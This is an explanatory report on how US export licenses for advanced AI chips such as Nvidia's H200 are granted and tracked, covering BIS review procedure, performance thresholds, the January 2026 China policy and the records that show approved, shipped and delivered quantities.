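# Licensed and Delivered AI Chip Exports: How Shipments Are Tracked and What Official Statements Can Confirm

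## What happens between an export license and a working AI chip?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in data centers. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. An export license is permission to send stated goods, up to a stated quantity or value, to named parties on stated conditions. It does not show that any goods have moved. The license holder may not have the chips yet, customs officers in the destination country can turn them away, and the buyer can leave them in crates for months after delivery.

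In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, a decision that the Congressional Research Service examines in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). By July 2026, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers. A congressional committee counted approvals for nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that "very few shipments against licenses" had taken place, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

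### Why the United States controls these chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licenses. It issues and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the current controls in October 2022 with a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule added an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List, the catalog of goods that may need a license. BIS gave military reasons first, writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems, and to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also objected to the use of AI surveillance tools to track citizens.

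BIS was also concerned about China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the government works to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS said this makes it harder to tell which goods will serve a restricted purpose. If so, the buyer's name alone is weak evidence of how a chip will be used, and it also matters who has the chip a year later.

From 2022, BIS reviewed most such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave it good reason not to. In January 2026, it moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China, subject to a list of conditions.

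### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by computing speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each of these operations, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. By industry convention that counts as two operations, so the TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. Bit length is the length in bits of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this. For example, counting multiplications and additions separately, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per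 second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800 at either length.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Data center chips at or above it fall under the strictest paragraph of entry 3A090, as do those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high enough performance per square millimeter of silicon.

The H200 makes a good worked example, with one trap in it. NVIDIA lists the chip at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That rate assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut. The dense rate is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the only step left is to multiply by the bit length:

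1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. Analysts at Bernstein Research also put the H200 at 15,832, the South China Morning Post reported. This is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the chip as almost ten times over the limit, which is true only for the lower threshold of 1,600. The H200 is below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review.

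The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants to state the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of each item on a license application. This is the sum across all the chips, so 1,000 H200s come to 15,832,000. Since November 2026, BIS has applied the same sum to data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for chips bound for data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (at least 758 H200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

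### From application to installation

A licensed chip passes through nine stages, and different people control each one.

| Stage | Who acts | What is true once it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Exporter | BIS has a request that names the goods, the quantity and the parties |
| Approval | BIS, with other reviewing agencies | The exporter may ship, up to the limit |
| Order | Buyer and seller | The buyer has committed to a number of chips |
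| Manufacture | Chip foundry and packaging firms | The chips exist |
| Export | Exporter and carrier | The chips have left the United States |
| Arrival | Carrier | The chips are at a port or airport in the destination |
| Import clearance | Customs officers of the destination | The chips may enter that customs territory |
| Delivery | Carrier or distributor | The end user has the chips |
| Installation | End user and its contractors | The chips are running |

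The early stages don't always happen in the same order. A buyer may order chips before the exporter applies for a license, and the seller may or may not have finished chips in stock when the approval comes. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs expanding H200 production as demand outstrips supply* describes TSMC's advanced production capacity as heavily contested, with Nvidia competing for it against large cloud companies that design their own chips.

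Chips bound for China go through an extra step between manufacture and export. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows the laboratory to test a representative sample. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must enter the United States before it can go to China under this policy.

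A U.S. export license does not give anyone the right to bring chips through Chinese customs, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not control import clearance. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states explicitly that a company that complies with the regulations must still obey the law of the destination country.

The party that receives the chips (the consignee) can differ from the party that will use them (the end user). For example, a distributor or server maker may sign for chips meant for someone else's data center. Those chips count only as shipped until the end user has them.

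After the chips are delivered, the buyer needs racks and enough power to run them. Nvidia's partners sell the standard H200 in servers of four or eight chips, and each chip can draw up to 700 watts. A thousand chips can therefore need up to 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the server.

These stages yield four counts:

- The approved quantity is the number of chips that licenses permit exporters to send.
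- The shipped quantity is the number of chips that have left the exporting country under a license.
- The delivered quantity is the number that the approved end user has received, after any import clearance.
- The installed quantity is the number running in the end user's data center.

For a single license on a single date, provided that everyone keeps to its terms, the four stand in a fixed order:

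approved ≥ shipped ≥ delivered ≥ installed

An approved quantity limits how large the other three can be, but an approval for 100,000 chips may lead to no deliveries. It is safer to infer earlier quantities from later ones. If someone could count 5,000 licensed chips running in a data center, then exporters must have shipped at least 5,000, and BIS must have approved at least that many. The dates also have to match, so an approval total from November and a shipment total from July do not give a delivery rate.

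### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The EAR divide the movement of a chip into three legal events. An export is a shipment out of the United States. If the goods only pass through other countries, BIS treats the shipment as an export to the final destination, so chips shipped through Seoul to Shanghai are an export to China.

A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A company in Malaysia that sends its H200s on to China is reexporting them. BIS claims authority over that second shipment because the EAR apply to American-origin items wherever they are, and to certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology, software or components. A chip can still be covered if it was made in Taiwan or has already been sold abroad.

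An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the chips don't move. For example, a cloud company in Shanghai makes an in-country transfer if it sells a rack of H200s to the firm renting the next room, or starts using the rack for a different purpose.

The January 2026 policy relaxed the review of exports from the United States but left reexports and in-country transfers under the presumption of denial. A Chinese company that receives H200s under a license therefore cannot assume that BIS will let it pass them to another Chinese company, even one that could have qualified for its own license.

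### Hong Kong

US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. BIS removed it as a separate destination in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. BIS argued that the law had undermined Hong Kong's autonomy and so raised the risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a place, user or use that the license or rules do not allow. Macau, which also has its own administration, is still listed separately, so the chip rules refer to "China or Macau".

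Hong Kong, however, still runs its own customs service and export controls. An exporter must file Electronic Export Information (EEI), the declaration to the US government when goods leave the country, under the requirements that apply to China, but the form may list Hong Kong as the destination. The Census Bureau's *Census Clarification on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Mandatory Filing Requirements* (2020) explained this to exporters within a week of the change. The license for a shipment can list China as the destination while the declaration lists Hong Kong.

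A chip can therefore complete a licensed export to China without entering the mainland. If the approved end user runs a data center in Hong Kong, the chip can go through every stage up to installation there without passing through mainland customs. If the end user is in Shenzhen, just across the boundary, the chip must also clear mainland customs. BIS does not treat the trip from Hong Kong to Shenzhen as a reexport, because it considers both part of the same country, but the trip becomes an in-country transfer if the end user or end use changes along the way. Quaggin's account of the July testimony combines the mainland and Hong Kong in one total, so it doesn't show how many chips had reached either.

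### One order of 1,000 chips

Suppose an American exporter obtains a license to send 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. The license names a Hong Kong distributor as the consignee and the cloud company as the end user. The order and the numbers are invented. Six months after approval, the status of the chips is as follows:

| Where the chips are | Approved | Shipped | Delivered | Installed |
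|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet made | 250 | | | |
| In a US warehouse, after testing | 150 | | | |
| In the distributor's Hong Kong warehouse | 250 | 250 | | |
| Awaiting mainland customs clearance | 50 | 50 | | |
| In crates at the cloud company | 140 | 140 | 140 | |
| Running in 20 servers of eight | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 160 |

Four different figures for the same order can all be accurate on the same day. A BIS official may say that the United States has approved 1,000 chips for a cloud company in China, while the exporter tells its investors that it has shipped 600. The cloud company may say that it has received 300, and its data center manager that 160 are running. A headline saying that China has obtained 1,000 chips would overstate the buyer's stock by 700, since only 300 have arrived.

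The exporter's statement that it shipped 600 chips to China is correct under the EAR, even though 250 of them are in Hong Kong. Mainland customs officers would count only 300 as having entered. If the cloud company had built its data center in Hong Kong instead, they would count zero, even with all 1,000 chips running.

Computing power falls along with the chip counts, from about 15.8 million TPP under the license to about 2.5 million in operating servers.

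Suppose the cloud company then sells 40 of its crated chips to another firm in Shenzhen without asking BIS, making an unauthorized in-country transfer. None of the four totals changes. The delivered quantity is still 300 because the approved end user did receive that many, although it now holds 260.

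## How does the Commerce Department approve an AI chip export, and what does approval allow?

To send AI chips to China, an exporter applies through SNAP-R, the online filing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The exporter lists the chips, quantity, price, recipient and intended use. BIS registers the application by entering it in its processing system, and then has 90 calendar days to decide the case or refer it to the President. That deadline and most of the procedure below come from BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that covers reviews.

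BIS grants a license based on what the exporter tells it. If the exporter made a misleading statement or hid a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, and any chips already shipped were exported without a license.

### Review and disputes

In the first nine days, BIS checks the application and asks for anything missing. It can then approve the application, warn the exporter that it intends to refuse, or return the application because the goods don't need a license. Otherwise it refers the application to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may each review any application, though they can let BIS handle certain types alone. BIS controls AI chips for reasons of regional stability, which mainly concern Defense and State. Energy concentrates on nuclear items.

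Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair considers their recommendations and decides. A department that loses there can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes. The last goes to the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the other two. If nobody appeals within five days, the latest decision stands.

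The time limits for these steps add up to exactly 90 days:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
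| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

An application can be pending for much longer than 90 days without BIS missing its deadline, because BIS excludes some delays from the count. It does not count time spent waiting for the exporter to answer questions or accept proposed conditions. It also excludes time spent on consultations with other governments that an agreement requires, and on pre-license checks (official inquiries into the buyer before approval) if officials request and report on them promptly.

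### Approval, denial and return without action

BIS can approve an application as submitted or with conditions. Denial takes longer because BIS must first send the exporter a letter stating that it intends to deny the application. The letter gives its reasons and any changes that might make approval possible. The exporter has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the exporter otherwise by the 45th day after the letter, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

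BIS can also return an application without action, for example when the application is missing something crucial that BIS cannot obtain. This is not a refusal, and the exporter may file again. But BIS treats the second filing as a new application, and the 90 days start over.

The denial rate is a poor guide to how many applications fail, because BIS also returns some without approving or denying them. In fiscal year 2023, BIS denied 2% of 37,943 applications, according to MarineLink, and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It neither approved nor denied the other 13% or so.

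### Processing times and backlogs in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In its annual report, BIS called this expeditious, noting that the average was 60 days in 2024 and that the government shut down for 43 days late in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the opposite conclusion in a July letter to the Commerce Department, comparing the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Both comparisons are accurate, and together they suggest that most of the slowdown came before Jeffrey Kessler took charge of BIS in March 2025.

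The average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one that has waited for a year does not affect it until BIS makes a decision. Two surveys of exporters help fill this gap, although both are small.

For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the think tank CSIS surveyed 31 export compliance managers in early 2026, about two-thirds of them at semiconductor companies. 56% of respondents said their reviews averaged more than 180 days, and only 22% said 90 days or less. Firms that named China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, a group of only seven firms. Several respondents said that applications for China seemed to stop at the last stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders.

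*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July survey of 31 respondents by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Two-thirds of companies had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

CSIS acknowledges that companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys. But the BIS average doesn't refute the survey results, because chip exports may be harder to review than the average application. Chip licenses took longer than usual even for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Transport Topics reports that these took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association gathered from its members.

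Warren suggested two causes for the delays. The Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and Kessler was reportedly holding up applications to go through their paperwork. Warren asked how many people had left BIS itself, and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. If they were not, departments would have no forum for resolving their disputes, and the deadlines in the table would have little effect.

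A bipartisan bill from Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa would require BIS to decide on license applications within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. In June 2026, the committee passed a bill on BIS's license administration, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

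### What a license fixes

A license covers the goods, parties and end uses that the exporter described in its application. For physical goods such as chips, BIS also sets a maximum quantity and a maximum value. The exporter may not exceed the quantity, but it may normally exceed the value by up to 10%. Suppose the license for 1,000 H200s in the earlier example was based on a price of $30,000 each (an invented figure), or $30 million in total. If the price rises, the exporter may normally ship up to $33 million worth of chips, but still no more than 1,000 of them.

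Licenses generally last four years, and BIS can extend them, for instance when the manufacturer cannot make the goods in time. A license issued in March 2026 could still cover a first shipment in early 2030. An exporter that has shipped nothing after six months may have dropped the sale or may just be waiting.

The exporter is responsible for meeting the conditions, except those BIS assigns to another party, such as a reporting duty for the buyer. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and BIS sometimes also requires it to collect their written acknowledgment.

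Unless a license condition forbids it, the exporter may lower the price, switch to a different intermediary in the destination country, or use a new address for the buyer in the same country, all without notifying BIS. The chips may therefore not be at the address on the license. A Chinese buyer normally needs new permission before transferring chips to another company, but companies approved as end users on the same license may transfer chips among themselves, within its conditions.

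For a larger change, such as a higher quantity or a new buyer, the exporter must apply for a replacement license. It cannot transfer its license to another company without written approval from BIS, which will approve only one transfer per license.

BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. If the chips are already on their way, it can order the carrier to unload them at a port or bring them back.

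### Why an approval is not an order

A license permits a shipment but does not oblige the exporter to ship or the buyer to buy. BIS tells exporters to keep all their licenses on file, "whether used or unused", so it clearly expects that some will never lead to a shipment.

A license also doesn't prove that the buyer has ordered anything. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced that H200 sales could go ahead, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 of the chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS approved far fewer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AMD received approvals for 75,000 chips for each of four buyers, including the ride-hailing company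 DiDi.

Businesses this different are unlikely to have each wanted exactly 75,000 chips, so the repeated figure looks much more like a limit than a count of orders. The license would look the same whether Tencent had ordered 445,000 chips from Nvidia, 75,000, or none.

### The January 2026 policy

Under case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve or deny a license application. To qualify for this review, an exporter must first show that its chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In its January rule, BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which should stop manufacturers from designing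 new chips to fit just under the limits.

Case-by-case review applies to end users in China or Macau, while applications to supply Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. An H200 is therefore harder to license for a Chinese company's data center in Singapore than for its data center in Shenzhen.

**Volume cap.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap in terms of shipments, but the binding text uses computing power:

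TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers

For a single model, the two versions give the same cap because every chip has the same TPP. If Nvidia had, hypothetically, shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. The US total counts shipments from the first commercial one to the date of the application, so the cap can rise with each application. Each model has its own cap, so Nvidia's sales do not raise the cap for AMD's chips.

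BIS's cap limits exports, not approvals, so licensed chips that stay in a warehouse don't count toward it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether an exporter is within the cap, because the exporter reports its US shipments to BIS and the rule does not require anyone to publish them.

**US supply.** The exporter must show that the United States has enough of the chips. It must also certify that it won't fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any order from an American customer, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips. Finally, it must certify that the Chinese order won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

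The promise about delays still applies after BIS issues the license. An exporter with a valid license, a buyer and finished chips could still be bound not to ship them if doing so would make an American customer wait.

**Buyer screening.** The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no party to the sale is on BIS's Entity List of restricted companies. Members of Congress have questioned how well these last two checks worked for some approved firms.

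These procedures matter most when the buyer is a cloud company, since its customers can use the chips over a network without receiving any. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries and territories. A cloud provider must also agree not to pass on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes it. This condition is ambitious because weights are computer files, and a copied file would be much harder for BIS to trace than a missing rack of servers.

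**Independent US testing.** A laboratory with headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips. Testing the chips in the United States also creates records of their passage through the country. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. It picks its own sample from each batch. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave.

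The test shows that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. It can't show who will use them.

An exporter can apply before it has all of its certifications. BIS will review the application case by case if the exporter commits to file the rest before export. BIS may therefore approve an export before the laboratory has tested any chips, and the exporter must still meet the remaining conditions before shipping.

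When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the change, Kessler argued for it, saying that export controls should keep up with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### The 25% charge

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow Nvidia's H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Nvidia agreed to give the government a 25% cut of those sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

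The January rule contains no such charge, and there are legal reasons to keep one out of a license, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for license applications. The administration instead used an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff took effect alongside the new review policy and uses the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

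Under the new policy, Nvidia's Taiwan-made chips must pass through the United States before going to China, so the government can collect its 25% tariff when they enter the country.

Customs officers apply the 25% tariff to a chip's declared import value, which may be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays. The tariff may therefore raise less than a 25% share of sales would. If a hypothetical chip had an import value of $20,000 and Nvidia sold it for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, while 25% of the sale would be $7,500. The tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, so the government earns nothing from an approval alone, and a payment doesn't show that the chip later left for China.

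### Reported pressure to approve H200 sales

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals for China, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of the three said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, Stanciuc writes. The sources are anonymous, and Stanciuc notes that the account has no independent confirmation.

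BIS can approve an export over a department's objection without breaking the rules. The chair of the Operating Committee may decide against a department, which then has five days to appeal. It would be more serious if BIS had issued licenses without sending the disputes to the committee, or if the departments had been unable to appeal. The published account does not show whether either happened. Warren raised the same point in July when asking whether the committees were meeting.

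BIS and Nvidia both defended the review on the day the report appeared, but they were responding to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licensing records, not to the report. A BIS spokesperson said that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That statement is compatible with The Information's account, since BIS can consult a department and then overrule it. J News Network reports that the Commerce Department also pointed to the January rule and its additional national security requirements.

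Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo said the process had lasted more than half a year and that approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The committee's records cover only about five months, from December 2025 to May 11, 2026, so Rizzo was presumably counting from an earlier date or including later decisions. The records support his claim about limited volumes, since BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything. Meeks disagreed and said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". A cut in quantity is weak evidence of scrutiny, because officials can reduce a number without looking closely at the buyer.

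The accusation of haste and the complaints that Kessler was holding up licenses could both be true if BIS moved H200 applications ahead of others. As a rough check, if the 75,000 chips approved for Tencent were BIS's answer to Nvidia's request of December 19, the review took at most 143 days. That is well over the 90-day limit, unless the clock was paused, but shorter than the 210-day median that CSIS found among firms selling mainly to China. However, The Information's sources described pressure "in recent months", and the records end in May, so the sources may have meant later applications that the committee's release does not cover.

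## Which records show that a licensed chip was shipped?

Before a licensed AI chip leaves the United States, the exporter or its agent must file Electronic Export Information (EEI). This declaration is the closest thing to an official record of shipment, but it is confidential, and the exporter files it before the plane takes off. Other people create records at other points along the way:

| Record | Who creates it | Who can see it | How soon it exists | What it proves |
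|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEI filing | Exporter or its US agent | The filer and authorized US agencies | At least two hours before a flight | The exporter declared a shipment under a license |
| Contracts, invoices, receipts | Exporter and buyer | Those companies, and BIS on request | From the order onward | What the seller sold, and sometimes what the buyer received |
| Laboratory certificate | Independent US laboratory | Exporter and BIS | Before export | The chips match the specifications in the application |
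| Reports under license conditions | The party that BIS names | BIS | When the license requires | Whatever BIS asked about, possibly delivery |
| Air waybill | Airline or its agent | Shipper, carrier, receiver and customs officers | When the airline takes the cargo | The airline accepted the crates |
| Import entry abroad | Importer or its broker | Customs officers at the destination | Around arrival | The importer declared the chips |
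| Serial number | Manufacturer | The manufacturer and whoever has the chip | At manufacture | Which chip it is |

### The export declaration

Exporters file Electronic Export Information (EEI) through the Automated Export System (AES). The Census Bureau uses the filings for trade statistics, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them for export control. Goods worth $2,500 or less often need no filing, but according to BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, an exporter must file for every shipment that needs a license, whatever its value.

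The eCFR's *General Requirements*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, list the fields. These matter most for a licensed chip:

- **License number.** This connects the shipment to a particular BIS license.
- **Classification.** The filer gives two codes: the export control entry, such as 3A090, and a ten-digit customs code.
- **Description.** It must be identical to the description on the license.
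- **Quantity.** The filer uses the unit that goes with the customs code. Some codes have no unit, and the filer then enters an "X" for the unit.
- **Value.** This is the seller's price to the foreign buyer, plus the cost of getting the goods to the US port or airport.
- **Ultimate consignee.** This is the party abroad that receives the shipment, as far as the seller knows at the time.
- **Date of export.** This is the scheduled departure date.

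The consignee field may name either the end user or a distributor. The filer lists the end user if the seller knows who that is and when it will get the chips, and lists the distributor if the distributor will hold the chips in stock for an unknown time. The filer must also describe the consignee as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or other. "Reseller" indicates that the consignee is expected to sell the chips on.

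The filing can also leave out where the plane lands. Exporters must give the foreign port for sea shipments but not for air shipments, and the airline's waybill number is optional too. An EEI filing for H200s can therefore list China as the destination without showing whether the chips flew to Shanghai or Hong Kong.

BIS has a separate rule for servers and other products that contain powerful chips but fall under different control entries. The filer must start the description with ".z", the relevant part of the classification, which makes these products easier to find among ordinary computers.

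The filer must submit the EEI at least two hours before scheduled departure for air cargo, or 24 hours before loading for cargo on a ship. AES then returns a confirmation number, the Internal Transaction Number (ITN). A licensed shipment may not leave without an ITN, even if AES is down. Some approved exporters may file up to five days after their goods leave, but BIS does not allow this for licensed goods.

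The government therefore learns of a licensed shipment very quickly, but its record is the exporter's description of a planned shipment. If the airline cancels the flight, AES will still show the export until the filer cancels or corrects the entry. One filing can also cover cargo that an airline splits between flights up to seven days apart.

A false statement in an EEI filing may violate the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS agents can open the crates, check the quantity and value against the filing, and stop the carrier from loading them. Without an inspection, the filing's reliability depends on the person who made it.

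### How AES matches filings to licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends its license data to the Automated Export System (AES), which uses it to reject filings with an invalid license number or an expired license. Filers once had to enter the expiration date, but BIS's 2014 clean-up rule for the *Export Administration Regulations* dropped that requirement because AES could look up the date.

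Since July 28, 2016, AES has also kept a running dollar balance for each BIS license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Decrementing Export Licenses in the Automated Commercial Environment (ACE)* (2016) explains that AES deducts the value of filings from the license value. It also sends the filer messages that can give the remaining value or warn that the filer has exceeded the license value or the 10% tolerance above it. AES still accepts the filing and issues an ITN, so the balance can fall below zero. An exporter that exceeds the tolerance breaks the terms of its license, but AES does not stop the shipment.

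BIS added these messages at industry's suggestion to help exporters track their licenses and catch mistakes. The notice does not mention any alert to BIS staff.

BIS can get the same information in other ways. Its Office of Technology Evaluation has analyzed AES data together with license applications, according to BIS's *Statistical Reports*. *AES message helps shippers keep track of export license values*, from the trade publication FreightWaves, reports that BIS itself tracks the value companies export against each license.

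The official guidance therefore shows that AES calculates a dollar balance automatically and that BIS has the data to work out what exporters have declared under a license, but not that anyone at BIS automatically sees the balance. Quaggin reported that Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been very few shipments against licenses. Kessler could have drawn on these data, but someone may have had to compile them first.

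A dollar balance is also an awkward way to count chips. An EEI filing has one field for the value of the shipment, including freight within the United States, and another for the license value, which comes from the license. The Census Bureau's *Determining Value & License Value* (2015) tells exporters to keep the two separate. BIS's notice does not specify which one AES deducts from the balance, which matters if the price changes.

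The invented license covers 1,000 H200s at $30,000 each, or $30 million in total. If the exporter sells the first 600 for $24,000 each and AES deducts the selling price, $15.6 million remains. That would cover 520 more chips at the original price, although the license allows only 400 more. If AES deducts the license price instead, $12 million remains, enough for exactly 400 chips. The notice does not describe a running count of units.

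### The exporter's own records

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Recordkeeping* rules, an exporter must keep its contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other papers on a sale for five years. The five years run from the export, from any later reexport, transfer or diversion that the exporter knows of, or from the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. If an exporter ships chips in 2026 and learns that the buyer resold them in 2029, it must keep the papers until 2034.

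Airlines and foreign buyers have a similar duty. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* reproduces a Census Bureau rule that requires all parties to an export to keep their shipping documents for five years from the date of export.

An exporter's private records can be much better evidence of delivery than an Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing. The exporter may have a receipt signed by the end user, or emails in which the buyer complains that a crate arrived late. Payment is weaker evidence because a buyer can pay in advance.

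But BIS sees these papers only if it asks. If a company in the United States refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. People abroad who must keep records under the EAR also have to produce them on request, but the rule contains no mention of a subpoena or court in their case. So BIS probably has a harder time getting papers from a distributor in Hong Kong than from an exporter in California.

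### Reports that a license can require

The laboratory certificate gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) another sign that a shipment is close, but BIS's January 2026 rule does not require anyone to report that the chips arrived.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can, however, require this of the buyer in an individual license. If the licenses for Tencent or DiDi include such a requirement, BIS could have delivery counts that never appear in AES. Outsiders would need to see the license conditions to know whether such reports exist, and the reports to know what they contain.

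A buyer that has passed chips to someone else has a reason to hide that in its report. BIS can compare the report with the exporter's papers or send someone to look at the chips.

### Freight papers

An airline or its agent issues an air waybill for the cargo. The exporter must give the airline proof that it has filed EEI, and this proof goes on the waybill or another loading document. Carriers that file a cargo manifest with US Customs and Border Protection must also include the proof in the manifest. Officials can therefore connect an EEI filing to the flight that carried the goods.

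A carrier's record that it loaded the cargo is better evidence of departure than the exporter's advance declaration. However, airline staff handle sealed crates, so while their records can show that 40 crates left for Hong Kong, the staff would normally rely on the shipper for the number of chips inside.

BIS also uses freight papers to keep goods on their approved route. The waybill must agree with the license, and it may not provide for delivery in a country where the license names no recipient. If a plane has to unload licensed chips in another country for which a license is also required, the carrier must inform the exporter and BIS. The exporter has ten days from the unloading to explain what happened and propose what to do with the chips. This is one of the few cases in which BIS automatically learns about events that happen after departure.

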